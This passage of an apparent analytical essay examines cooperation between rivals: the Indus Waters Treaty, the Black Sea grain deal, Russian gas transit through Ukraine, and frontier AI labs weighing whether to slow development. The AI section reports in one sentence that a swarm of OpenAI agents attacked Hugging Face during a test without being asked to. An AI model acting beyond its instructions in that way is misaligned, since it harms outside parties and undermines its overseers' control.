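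The two countries made the exchange gradually. For ten years India continued to supply water from the eastern rivers while Pakistan built the replacement works. Pakistan could ask for more time, but the Bank would then return some of India's money from a reserve. Because delay cost Pakistan something, India did not have to judge whether Pakistan was building as fast as it could.

### Limits on Indian dams

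India must let the western rivers flow to Pakistan, with exceptions for household use, some farming and hydroelectric power. India's Ministry of Water Resources' *Brief Provisions of Indus Waters Treaty 1960* adds that India may store up to 3.6 million acre-feet (about 4.4 cubic kilometres), which is less than 3 per cent of those rivers' annual flow.

The treaty also restricts the design of hydroelectric plants. A run-of-river plant uses the river's natural flow and keeps only a small working pool, called pondage. India has to avoid low outlets and gated spillways if it can, and otherwise place them as high in the dam as possible. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025), Pakistan worried during the negotiations that India could empty its reservoirs and then hold back a lot of water to refill them.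 Emptying a reservoir could flood the land downstream or bury it in silt, and refilling one could leave crops without water.

These limits keep the possible harm small. The Baglihar plant on the Chenab is allowed 37.5 million cubic metres of pondage. If the river were carrying 200 cubic metres a second, India could stop it for only about two days before the pool was full.

Pakistan also has time to respond to a violation. India must send Pakistan the design of a new plant at least six months before construction starts, and a large dam takes years to build. Engineers can check the height of a gate on a drawing, but a promise about how India will operate it would need constant monitoring.

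Each country appoints a commissioner, usually an engineer, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission, which must meet at least once a year. The governments exchange daily flow readings every month. If the commissioners disagree, either country can take certain technical questions to a neutral expert, an engineer whose decision on a particular plant is final. A court of arbitration, a temporary panel of lawyers and engineers, can decide any dispute about the treaty, and its rulings bind both countries. The World Bank helps appoint the neutral experts and arbitrators but cannot enforce their decisions. A neutral expert ruled on India's Baglihar plant in 2007. In 2013 a court allowed India to divert water through its Kishenganga plant but ordered it to leave a minimum flow in the river.

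India was upstream and could have refused any limits on its use of the rivers, but it gave up little by accepting them in 1960. The western rivers run through deep mountain valleys, so India could not have diverted much of their water. The eastern rivers were close to the land it wanted to irrigate, and the treaty freed them from Pakistani claims. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) recounts that Prime Minister Nehru said at the signing that the treaty's value was more psychological than material.

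### Through three wars

When India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, Pakistan was still building its canals, and India kept paying its instalments. Breaking the treaty would have put India in conflict with the World Bank and six governments that were also paying for the works.

The transition period was over by the war of 1971. India won decisively and could have demanded new terms, but the peace agreement of 1972 left the treaty unchanged. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, they fought in the mountains around Kargil in Kashmir, and again neither withdrew from the treaty.

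India had little to gain by breaking the treaty during these wars. It had hardly any dams on the western rivers, and each war ended long before it could have built one. India may therefore have complied mainly because it had made few promises it was tempted to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same doubt about treaties in general.

The treaty also lacked the mutual retaliation that Axelrod's theory depends on. Pakistan is downstream, so it could not respond to a breach by cutting off India's water. Once the transition ended, India controlled the eastern rivers whatever Pakistan did, and what remained of the treaty for India was mostly obligations. India's reasons to meet them came largely from outside the treaty. Pakistan might go to war over water, and lenders and other governments would object to a breach. India also had to consider the example it would set for China, which is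 upstream of India on the Brahmaputra.

### From quarrels over dams to suspension

The limits became a greater burden on India when it began to build dams. Under a 1978 agreement about the Salal dam on the Chenab, India sealed the dam's low outlets, and silt then filled most of the reservoir.

In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration to examine Kishenganga and another Indian plant, Ratle. Two months later India asked for a neutral expert to consider nearly the same questions. The World Bank paused both requests until 2022 and then let both proceed. *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) reports that the Bank acknowledged this posed "practical and legal challenges". India refused to recognise the court. The commission last met in May 2022, and India formally asked to renegotiate the treaty in 2023 and 2024.

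On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reproduces the statements that followed. On 23 April India said it was holding the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. Its formal letter the next day also cited population change, the need for clean energy and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate.

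Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian airlines and suspended trade. It also warned that it would treat any attempt to withhold its water as an act of war (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). In a letter of 8 May, Pakistan said that "abeyance" had no meaning in international law, that the treaty remained in force and that India could take its complaints to a court of arbitration. The two countries exchanged military strikes from 6 May until a ceasefire on 10 May, which did not bring India back to the treaty.

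Outlook India reports that India ended commission meetings, data sharing and participation in dispute proceedings, but did not divert water, largely because it lacked the means to do so on a large scale. Pakistan told the court that the Chenab's flow had varied sharply at the start of May 2025 and again from the end of the month. It believed that India had emptied and refilled the Baglihar reservoir. The court did not decide in its June award whether India had done so.

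Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) adds that India began work to increase the capacity of two reservoirs. Pakistan can still measure the water when it arrives but no longer gets regular upstream readings from India. In August 2025, India warned of floods through diplomatic channels instead of the commission.

### The court's rulings and the position in late 2026

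The treaty provides for a court of seven arbitrators, but the court has only five because India did not appoint its two. On 27 June 2025 the court ruled that India could not end a case by suspending the treaty after the case had begun. It relied partly on a 1972 judgment in another dispute between India and Pakistan, in which the International Court of Justice warned that states could otherwise escape any court by declaring a treaty suspended. It did not decide whether holding the treaty in abeyance was lawful. According to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension*, India replied that it was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" while the treaty was in abeyance.

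On 8 August 2025 the court interpreted the limits on dams strictly, ruling that India must follow them even where good engineering practice would favour another design. It made a further award on pondage in May 2026 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage*, 2026).

India did not attend the April 2026 hearing on whether the treaty was still in force, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). On 31 August the court ruled unanimously that the treaty was still in force. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) explains that the court rejected each reason India had given in public. The court found that population growth and energy needs did not meet the strict legal test for a fundamental change of circumstances, and that support for terrorism, even if India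 could prove it, would not breach a treaty about water.

The court also told India not to pour concrete above certain levels at Ratle until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which the court expects in July 2027. But The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* says the neutral expert's proceedings had stopped after India suspended the treaty.

India rejected the ruling and said it would have no effect on its projects. An article posted by the Embassy of India in Thimphu (2026) suggests that Pakistan broke the treaty by going to the court improperly. Pakistan cited the ruling in a letter to members of the United Nations Security Council, which India dismissed on 22 September. As of October 2026, India still considered the treaty in abeyance.

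### Why India acted in 2025

India had come to value the treaty less. Its population had more than tripled since 1960, it wanted more hydroelectric power, and its economy had grown from about five times the size of Pakistan's in 2000 to about ten times. India wanted better terms, as Fearon's work on shifting power would suggest. But these changes took decades, and until April 2025 India had responded by asking to renegotiate.

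Suspension also gave India little extra water. An undated summary by India's Ministry of Water Resources says India had not yet built any of the storage the treaty allowed. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) concludes that India could use little more of the western rivers without reservoirs. Large storage or diversion is still years away, according to Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026). The more immediate benefit was freedom to clear silt and build plants without waiting for Pakistan's objections. That freedom will become more valuable as India finishes more dams.

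India also described the suspension as a response to betrayal, saying that it had signed the treaty in "a spirit of good will and friendship" and that Pakistan had violated that spirit. Yet India had kept the treaty through three wars and after gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. Trust was low throughout, so low trust alone cannot explain why India suspended the treaty in April 2025.

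The timing is easiest to explain if India was using the treaty to pressure Pakistan in another dispute. India suspended the treaty the day after the attack, and its condition for restoring it concerned terrorism rather than water. Asianet Newsable's *Indus Waters Treaty to stay in abeyance till Pak ends terror* reports that the foreign ministry was still repeating that condition more than a year later. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, told the German broadcaster DW that abeyance gave India "a new point of leverage". Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already said in 2016, after militants attacked an army base at Uri, that blood and water could not flow together, and India delayed commission meetings for several months.

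By 2025 the treaty had become less valuable to India, so India had less to lose by suspending it. This helps to explain why India acted then but left the treaty alone in 2008 and stopped short of suspension in 2016, a difference that pressure alone does not explain. Suspension also let the government respond to public anger at once, before it had built anything that could hold back the rivers. The attack probably determined when India acted, while the long dispute over dams made it more willing to target the treaty. Official statements do not show how much each mattered to ministers.

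The suspension fits Axelrod's view better than the view that cooperation requires good will, since India's stake in the treaty had shrunk, while distrust was not new. But the repeated prisoner's dilemma treats each relationship as a single game. India and Pakistan had several disputes at once, and one side could give up cooperation in one to try to gain something in another.

India's condition will be hard to meet because nobody can verify that a government has "irrevocably" stopped supporting militants the way inspectors can measure a dam. Even if Pakistan accepted the condition, India would have to trust Pakistan's future intentions, and Pakistan would have to trust India to restore the treaty and not suspend it again after the next attack.

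## Grain and gas: trade between Russia and Ukraine at war

The wars that the Indus treaty survived lasted weeks or months. Russia and Ukraine have fought every day since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Yet for almost a year Russia let ships carrying Ukrainian grain through its Black Sea blockade, and for almost three years Ukraine carried Russian gas to Europe.

### Separate signatures in Istanbul

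On 22 July 2022 Russia and Ukraine accepted the Black Sea Grain Initiative by signing separate documents. According to CFTS's *Agreement on unblocking grain exports from Ukrainian ports signed in Istanbul*, Ukraine's infrastructure minister signed one with the Turkish defence minister and António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General. The Turkish minister and Guterres then signed a similar one with the Russian defence minister. Each side had made its promises to Turkey and the United Nations, so breaking them would also let down Turkey, which both sides needed.

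Russia and Ukraine remained enemies after signing the grain deal. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the next day, but the first grain ship still left on 1 August.

The United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* covered the ports of Odesa, Chornomorsk and Yuzhny. A Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, with officials from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the United Nations, registered each ship and approved its schedule. A joint team searched each inbound ship near the Turkish straits for unauthorised cargo and people. The ship then followed an agreed corridor to Ukraine, loaded, and returned for a second search. The parties promised not to attack the ships or the port facilities they used, and warships, military aircraft and drones had to keep their distance from the corridor.

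Russia's main worry was that supposedly empty ships would bring in weapons, and the searches meant it did not have to take Ukraine's word that they were empty. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the centre also tracked ships by satellite and from land. Ukraine could detect an attack on a ship without inspectors, but it had to rely on Russia having reasons not to attack. At any moment, only the ships at sea or in port were at risk.

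### Who gained from the grain

The United Nations (2023) reported that by mid-July 2023 ships had made 1,003 voyages from the three ports and carried 32.8 million tonnes of food to 45 countries. About half was corn and a quarter wheat. Asia took 46 per cent, western Europe 40 per cent and Africa 12 per cent. The World Food Programme shipped about 725,000 tonnes of wheat to Afghanistan, Yemen and five African countries.

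Russia complained that a humanitarian scheme had become a business. Its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements* (2023) says that 26.3 million tonnes, about 80 per cent of the total, went to countries with high or above-average incomes, and less than 3 per cent to a group of the poorest. *Determined* (2023), the annual report of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, says that developing countries took 57 per cent. Both figures can be right, because China, a large buyer, counts as a developing country but has an above-average income in the World Bank's classification. The agreement set no quotas for destinations, and grain sold to a rich country still lowers the price a poor one pays. Guterres credited the Istanbul agreements with helping to cut world food prices by more than 23 per cent from their peak in March 2022, although prices had already fallen considerably before the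 first ship sailed.

Ukraine gained export income and made room in its silos for the next harvest. Russia's gains were less direct. It got a say over what entered Ukraine's main ports, goodwill from Turkey and grain-importing countries, and a promise of help with its own exports. But Russia is also the world's largest wheat exporter, so every successful voyage helped a competitor.

### Four days without Russia

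On 29 October 2022, drones attacked Russia's Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol, and Russia suspended its participation in the initiative. It said Ukraine had used the corridor for military purposes, which Ukraine denied.

After Russia suspended its participation in the grain deal, Ukraine, Turkey and the United Nations continued without it. On 31 October, United Nations and Turkish inspectors completed 46 searches and 14 ships used the corridor, according to UNRIC's *Black Sea grain deal shipments on hold Wednesday, following Russia suspension* (2022). An Odesa official quoted in RFE/RL's *Record Volumes Of Grain Leaving Ukraine Ports Despite Russia's Withdrawal* said that 354,500 tonnes left that day, more than ever before. Russia called the traffic unacceptable but did not fire on the ships. The three parties then agreed to send no ships on 2 November.

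Russia rejoined the grain initiative that same day. Its defence ministry said that the United Nations and Turkey had obtained written guarantees that Ukraine would not use the corridor or the ports for fighting (Interfax, *Russia resuming participation in Black Sea Grain Initiative*). Ukraine's foreign ministry replied that it had promised nothing beyond the July terms, RFE/RL reported. Because messages passed through Istanbul, Moscow could present the guarantees as a concession even though Kyiv regarded them as a restatement of the July terms.

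Russia may have wanted the guarantees, or it may have found that leaving would not stop the ships unless it was prepared to sink them. Sinking a merchant ship that Turkish and United Nations inspectors had just cleared would have angered Turkey and the grain-importing countries whose support Russia was seeking. In either case, Russia need not have changed its opinion of Ukraine in those four days.

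### Short renewals and slow inspections

The parties renewed the initiative in November 2022 for another 120 days. They renewed it again in March 2023 but disagreed about the length. Ukraine and Turkey said 120 days, while Russia said 60, according to Michigan Public (2023). DW noted that the United Nations announced the renewal without giving its length. In May, after Russia had again threatened to leave, President Erdoğan of Turkey announced a two-month extension, as PBS reported in *Russia agrees to extend Ukraine grain shipping deal another 2 months*. Together, the two 60-day periods matched the 120 days that Ukraine and Turkey had announced in March, and the United Nations later counted only two renewals, in November and March.

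Meanwhile, inspections slowed. Joint teams completed 5.6 a day in March 2023, 3.1 in May and 0.8 in the first half of July. Monthly exports fell from a peak of 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022 to 1.3 million in May 2023. Kyiv Independent's *Erdogan* cites a Ukrainian ministry's claim that Russian delays had kept 15 to 18 million tonnes off the world market. United Nations figures confirm the slowdown, but the UN did not assign blame and recorded only that not all the parties had approved the waiting ships.

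If Ukraine was right, Russia was withholding cooperation without openly breaking its promise. Ukraine could see this happening but could not respond in kind, because the centre did not handle Russian ships.

Ukraine controlled part of a pipeline that had carried Russian ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser, from Togliatti to Yuzhny. The initiative allowed ammonia exports, but none took place. From 29 April no ship received permission to go to Yuzhny. Russia said Ukraine had tried to trade the pipeline for more ports and more kinds of cargo, and had then blown it up on 5 June. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian shelling.

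### What Russia said it was owed

Russia had signed a second document in Istanbul, the United Nations' *Memorandum of Understanding* on Russian food and fertiliser exports. Western sanctions did not formally cover these goods, but banks, insurers and shipping companies often avoided handling them. The United Nations Secretariat promised to "endeavor" to persuade governments and companies to exempt the goods in practice. The memorandum ran for three years and stated that it was not a treaty and created no legal obligations.

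Russia was therefore relying on a party that could not deliver what Russia wanted. The United States, Britain and the European Union had imposed the sanctions, and none of them had signed anything in Istanbul. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the Istanbul agreements* (2023) listed five demands two weeks before the initiative expired. Guterres answered most of them in the United Nations' *The Secretary-General press remarks on the Black Sea Initiative* (2023), where he quoted a letter he had sent to Vladimir Putin.

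| Russian demand | Russia's complaint | The United Nations' position |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect Rosselkhozbank, the state agricultural bank, to the SWIFT payment-message network | Still cut off | It had arranged a payment channel through JP Morgan and proposed SWIFT access for a subsidiary |
| Spare parts for farm machinery | Still banned as possible military goods | No specific answer in the remarks |
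| Reopen the ammonia pipeline | Ukraine had destroyed it | Damage reported, condition unknown |
| Insurance and transport | Prohibitive rates and closed ports | American and British licences had helped, and rates were falling |
| Release of frozen assets | Accounts still frozen | Fertiliser companies had regained over 70 per cent of the assets on Russia's original list |

Guterres also quoted Russian trade associations as saying that grain exports were high and fertiliser exports close to full recovery. This answered the complaint well but gave Russia little reason to stay. If Russia could already sell its harvest, the initiative had little more to offer it than easier banking.

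On 17 July 2023 Russia refused to extend the initiative and withdrew its safety guarantees. It said it would consider returning once it saw "concrete results rather than promises and assurances". Ukraine had attacked the bridge between Russia and Crimea a few hours earlier, but the Kremlin said the decision was unconnected, and Russia's complaints were older than the attack. Russia had already distrusted Ukraine when it signed, but by the time it left it expected to gain less from the deal, as Axelrod's claim predicts.

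### The corridor that Ukraine defends

From 20 July Russia treated every ship heading for a Ukrainian port as a possible carrier of military cargo, according to Riviera, and it began bombing the ports heavily. In August Ukraine opened its own corridor, in which ships keep close to the coast and soon reach the waters of Romania and Bulgaria, both NATO members. Ukraine had sunk the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet in 2022, and during 2023 its missiles and sea drones drove most of Russia's larger warships from Crimea to ports further east.

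Shipowners also needed insurance. In November 2023 insurers at Lloyd's of London and the broker Marsh launched a scheme called Unity, which covered up to $50 million of damage to a ship and another $50 million of liability (Cohn and Saul, 2023, *Marsh, Lloyd's, Ukraine Launch War Risk Ship Insurance to Cut Grain Costs*). Ukrainian state banks backed it. In March 2024 the scheme's organisers extended it to all non-military cargo, including iron ore and steel (Insurance Journal, 2024). An insurer can set its price by estimating how likely a missile or mine is to hit a ship, without needing a promise from Russia.

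Ukrainian officials' figures suggest that the corridor has carried more than the initiative did. The first two corridor totals below come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Some 100 mln tonnes of grain transported via Ukrainian sea corridor* (2026), and the last comes from Komersant Ukrainian. The monthly averages are the totals divided by the number of months they cover.

| Route and cargo | Period | Million tonnes | Average per month |
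|---|---|---|---|
| Grain initiative, all food | August 2022 to mid-July 2023 | 32.8 | 2.9 |
| Ukrainian corridor, grain only | August 2023 to January 2026 | 100 | 3.4 |
| Ukrainian corridor, all cargo | August 2023 to January 2026 | 168.9 | 5.8 |
| Ukrainian corridor, all cargo | August 2023 to mid-July 2026 | 208 | 5.9 |

Deterrence keeps the corridor open, rather than cooperation. Russia has promised nothing, gains nothing from the traffic and attacks the parts it can reach. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine's seaports processed 40 million tonnes of cargo in 2026* (2026) quotes a minister as saying that Russia had launched more than 1,500 strike drones at the ports since the start of the year. Russian warships stay out of the western Black Sea because Ukraine would probably sink them. This differs from the tacit truces in the trenches, where soldiers chose not to hurt each other although they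 could have.

In August 2023 Ukraine attacked a Russian tanker and warned that Russian ports were no longer safe, so Russia may have spared some merchant ships at sea for fear of losing its own. If so, both sides showed some restraint, but not much. In late 2025 Ukrainian sea drones hit tankers linked to Russia's oil trade, and Putin threatened to cut Ukraine off from the sea.

Once the corridor worked, Ukraine had less reason to bargain for a new initiative, because it no longer had to wait for Russian inspectors and could export metals as well as food. Ukraine bears the costs of air defence, port damage and insurance, which export tonnage does not measure.

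### Russian gas through Ukraine

Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, and Naftogaz, its Ukrainian counterpart, signed the gas contract on 30 December 2019, before the full-scale war and a day before the previous contract expired. They had little reason to think well of each other, since disputes between the two countries had interrupted gas supplies in 2006 and 2009, and Ukraine had stopped buying gas directly from Russia in 2015. The European Commission mediated the settlement, in which Gazprom also paid $2.9 billion that an arbitration tribunal in Stockholm had awarded to Naftogaz, and Naftogaz dropped its remaining claims. Russia needed the route through Ukraine because American sanctions had just halted work on Nord Stream 2, a pipeline that would have bypassed the country.

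The contract ran for five years and required Gazprom to pay for the capacity it booked, whether or not it used it. Ukraine expected these payments to total more than $7 billion.

| Year | Capacity booked, in billion cubic metres | Approximate volume carried |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65 | 56 |
| 2021 | 40 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 | 20 |
| 2023 | 40 | 15 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 |

In May 2022 Ukraine closed one of the two entry points, which had handled about a third of the flow, saying that Russian troops had interfered with a compressor station there. It asked Gazprom to send the gas through the other entry point, at Sudzha. Gazprom said this was technically impossible and from then on paid only for the gas it sent. Naftogaz went to arbitration, and in 2025 a tribunal in Switzerland ordered Gazprom to pay it about $1.4 billion. Both companies kept carrying out the rest of the contract during the dispute.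 Gas continued to flow even after Ukrainian troops captured the town of Sudzha, including the Russian metering station, in August 2024.

Theft or a shortfall would have shown up within hours, because Ukraine measured the gas as it entered from Russia and operators in neighbouring countries measured it as it left. Each day's delivery was also small compared with the whole trade. By the end, Russia was selling roughly $5 billion of gas a year by this route, or about $14 million a day. If Ukraine had taken the gas, it would have gained a few days' supply and angered Slovakia and Austria, which were waiting for it.

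This may explain why the contract held until the morning it expired. Both sides knew the end date, but there was nothing worth stealing on the last day, and they would still have to deal with the European customers afterwards.

### Why Ukraine let the contract expire

By common estimates, in the last years of gas transit Ukraine earned about $800 million a year in fees and Russia earned $5 billion from sales. Ukraine spent part of its fees on running the pipelines. Russia was willing to continue, but Ukraine refused, and the gas stopped on 1 January 2025. President Zelensky said that Ukraine would not let Russia earn billions more while it was killing Ukrainians. He was prepared to consider further transit if the buyers withheld Russia's money until the war ended, which would have kept Ukraine's gain and postponed Russia's.

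This is one of the clearer examples of concern with relative gains, since Ukraine gave up income to deny Russia a larger amount. On these figures, renewal would not have been worthwhile if Ukraine counted each dollar Russia earned as a loss of more than 16 cents to itself.

Ukraine felt the same way about Russian revenue in 2022 but kept the gas flowing, because it benefited more from the transit then. Its European supporters badly needed the gas, and breaking the contract early could have lost Ukraine their support and led to a lawsuit. By the end of 2024 most of them had found other suppliers, and the European Commission said the EU could manage without the route, though Slovakia still objected strongly. Ukraine continued to carry Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia during 2025, so it did not refuse every kind of transit that paid for Russia's war.

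Some Ukrainians had hoped that the gas transit contract protected their gas network from attack. Russia bombed Ukrainian gas production much more heavily in 2025, after the contract expired, which is consistent with it having offered some protection. But Russia had already attacked gas storage sites in 2024, and by 2025 both countries were striking more of each other's energy industry.

### What the intermediaries supplied

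Both arrangements depended on each side's beliefs about the other's incentives, which is the middle grade of reliance, and neither required belief in the other's good will. Ukraine had to believe that Russia valued its relations with Turkey and its income from European customers, and Russia had to believe that Ukraine wanted to sell grain and keep its supporters.

The intermediaries strengthened those incentives because neither side wanted to offend them. They also did practical work that the enemies would have struggled to do together. Turkey provided the anchorage, the United Nations ran the office, and foreign gas operators read the meters at Ukraine's western borders. The gas buyers paid Gazprom, so Ukraine never had to handle the money.

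They could not create a gain that depended on someone outside the bargain. The United Nations worked for a year on sanctions it had no power to lift, and Russia could reasonably say that these efforts did not amount to results. Gazprom's customers, by contrast, controlled what they were offering.

### Limited arrangements since 2025

In March 2025 the United States tried to restore safety in the Black Sea by holding separate talks with each side and issuing separate statements, much as in Istanbul. Russia then said the arrangement would take effect only after Rosselkhozbank and other banks had regained access to SWIFT. They did not regain it, and the arrangement never began. A 30-day pause in attacks on energy sites, announced the same month, had no agreed monitors. Each government accused the other of breaking it, and it lapsed in April.

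The memorandum on Russian exports ended in July 2025, two years after the grain initiative did. UNCTAD's *Memorandum of Understanding with the Russian Federation* (2025) records the last consultations in Geneva. Russia blamed the growing number of sanctions, according to Africanews' *UN-Russia agricultural export memorandum will not be extended* (2025).

Smaller and quicker exchanges have gone better. After talks in Istanbul in May 2025, each side returned 1,000 prisoners over three days, and talks in Abu Dhabi in February 2026 led each to return another 157. In October 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency arranged local truces around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which had been without outside electricity for four weeks. Russia occupies the station, but an accident there could contaminate land on both sides of the front. The truces needed to last only until technicians had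 repaired the power lines.

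## Rival AI laboratories, 2023–2026

The main American companies building frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable artificial intelligence systems, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for customers, engineers and investors. Several of their leaders say the technology could cause a catastrophe if companies develop it too fast. They are commercial rivals rather than enemies, but each has to decide whether to slow down without knowing what the others will do.

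In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Each company may gain if all of them take more care but lose if it alone does, because less careful rivals can get ahead in the meantime. They listed five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it is confident that the others will cooperate, it gains a lot if they all do, it loses little if it cooperates alone, it gains little by exploiting the others' restraint, and it loses a lot if nobody holds back. The last four correspond to the payoffs R, S, T and P in the prisoner's dilemma. The first is a belief about the other players, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

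In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Felstead reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that tens of thousands of people signed it but no laboratory paused. He thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers by studying them. If he is right, the laboratories had little to gain from pausing in 2023 and would have refused even if they had trusted each other.

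### When two profit-seeking firms would slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a stop to a maximum speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance equally.

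Safety research also advances, at a steady rate below the firms' maximum speed. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is level with safety research or behind it. Once that firm is ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms are "racing" if both develop at full speed and "pacing" if both stay level with safety research.

Suppose that a firm at full speed increases its profit at a rate of 40 per cent a year, that a rival at full speed takes away 20 points of that growth, and that safety advances at half the maximum speed. Profits then grow at 20 per cent a year if both firms race and 10 per cent if both pace. Pacing costs each firm 10 points of growth, so it is worthwhile only if racing would bring a disaster at a rate of at least 10 per cent a year. (This assumes that the rate is the same however far ahead of safety the leader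 is.)

At disaster rates between 10 and 20 per cent, the firms may end up either racing or pacing, much as in a stag hunt. A firm gains by pacing if its rival also paces. But a firm level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. At a disaster rate of 15 per cent, and with future profit discounted at 25 per cent a year, pacing is worth about 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing only 5 times. Two firms that expect each other to race will still both race.

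Above 20 per cent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is ahead of its rival and level with safety then gains by slowing down for a while, even if the rival never slows, so it can rely on its own payoff alone.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. A firm could speed up in secret and build a lead that its rival could not close by racing afterwards. The table applies their formulas to the figures above.

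| Yearly rate of disaster when the leader is ahead of safety | What can last if each firm sees the other's progress at once | Longest delay before release at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing only | None |
| 11% | Racing or pacing | About 8 months |
| 12% | Racing or pacing | About 17 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | About 4 years |
| 25% | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Any |

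The delay matters most when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Real delays can last for months. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

In the model, firms can also leave cooperation too late. If safety is far enough behind, the leader prefers to race for ever and accept the danger, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

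The model leaves out several features of the real industry, which has more than two companies that disagree about the risk. A company that put the rate at 5 per cent would race against one that put it at 15. Safety in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a firm cannot use a pause to make its own systems safer. The model also fixes the maximum speed, while Amodei worries that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. Firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain.

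### From a promise to pause to outside evaluators

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it revised this policy and dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not. In June its research institute published an essay on what Anthropic would do instead. According to Felstead, the institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so and Anthropic could verify it. The institute argued that stopping alone would change which company led but would not give society time to decide what to do.

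An unconditional promise protects the public if the company keeps it, but gives rivals no reason to stop, since they benefit from it whether or not they stop. A conditional promise gives them a reason, much as tit for tat does. But tit for tat cooperates in the first round, while Anthropic's June statement left the first move to somebody else. Tech Trenches called the statement a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

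In July employees of the frontier companies asked the American government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month and later 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

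The letter did not commit any company to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Two firms that would both rather slow down may keep racing because neither knows the other's preference. A public list of senior people from several companies helps reveal those preferences, although a signature does not show what a company will do when slowing down becomes expensive.

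Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

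Anthropic committed to taking the first step alone and invited governments to require it of others. This resembles the small, announced concession that opens Osgood's plan for the superpowers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. OpenAI promised evaluators a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

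A company also benefits from admitting evaluators even if its rivals do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic gains staff whether or not its rivals copy the practice, and they copy it to stop losing candidates, so neither side has to trust the other. But the evidence is his own account of his company's recruitment, and applicants have an obvious reason to praise the values of the company they want to join.

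### What the evaluators can see

On 15 October Anthropic said that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had Anthropic equipment, office space and much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

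Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Governments faced the same problem with arms inspectors. A third party can help, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in Iran, but the AI companies choose their own evaluators, so rivals and the public have reason to doubt those evaluators.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but says the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

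Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the delay in their model by making internal progress visible before release. METR's arrangement may not reveal that much. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so a rival might learn that Anthropic had broken a safety promise but not how capable its newest model was. One company's openness is also not enough, because pacing requires each company to see the others' progress.

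### The White House accord

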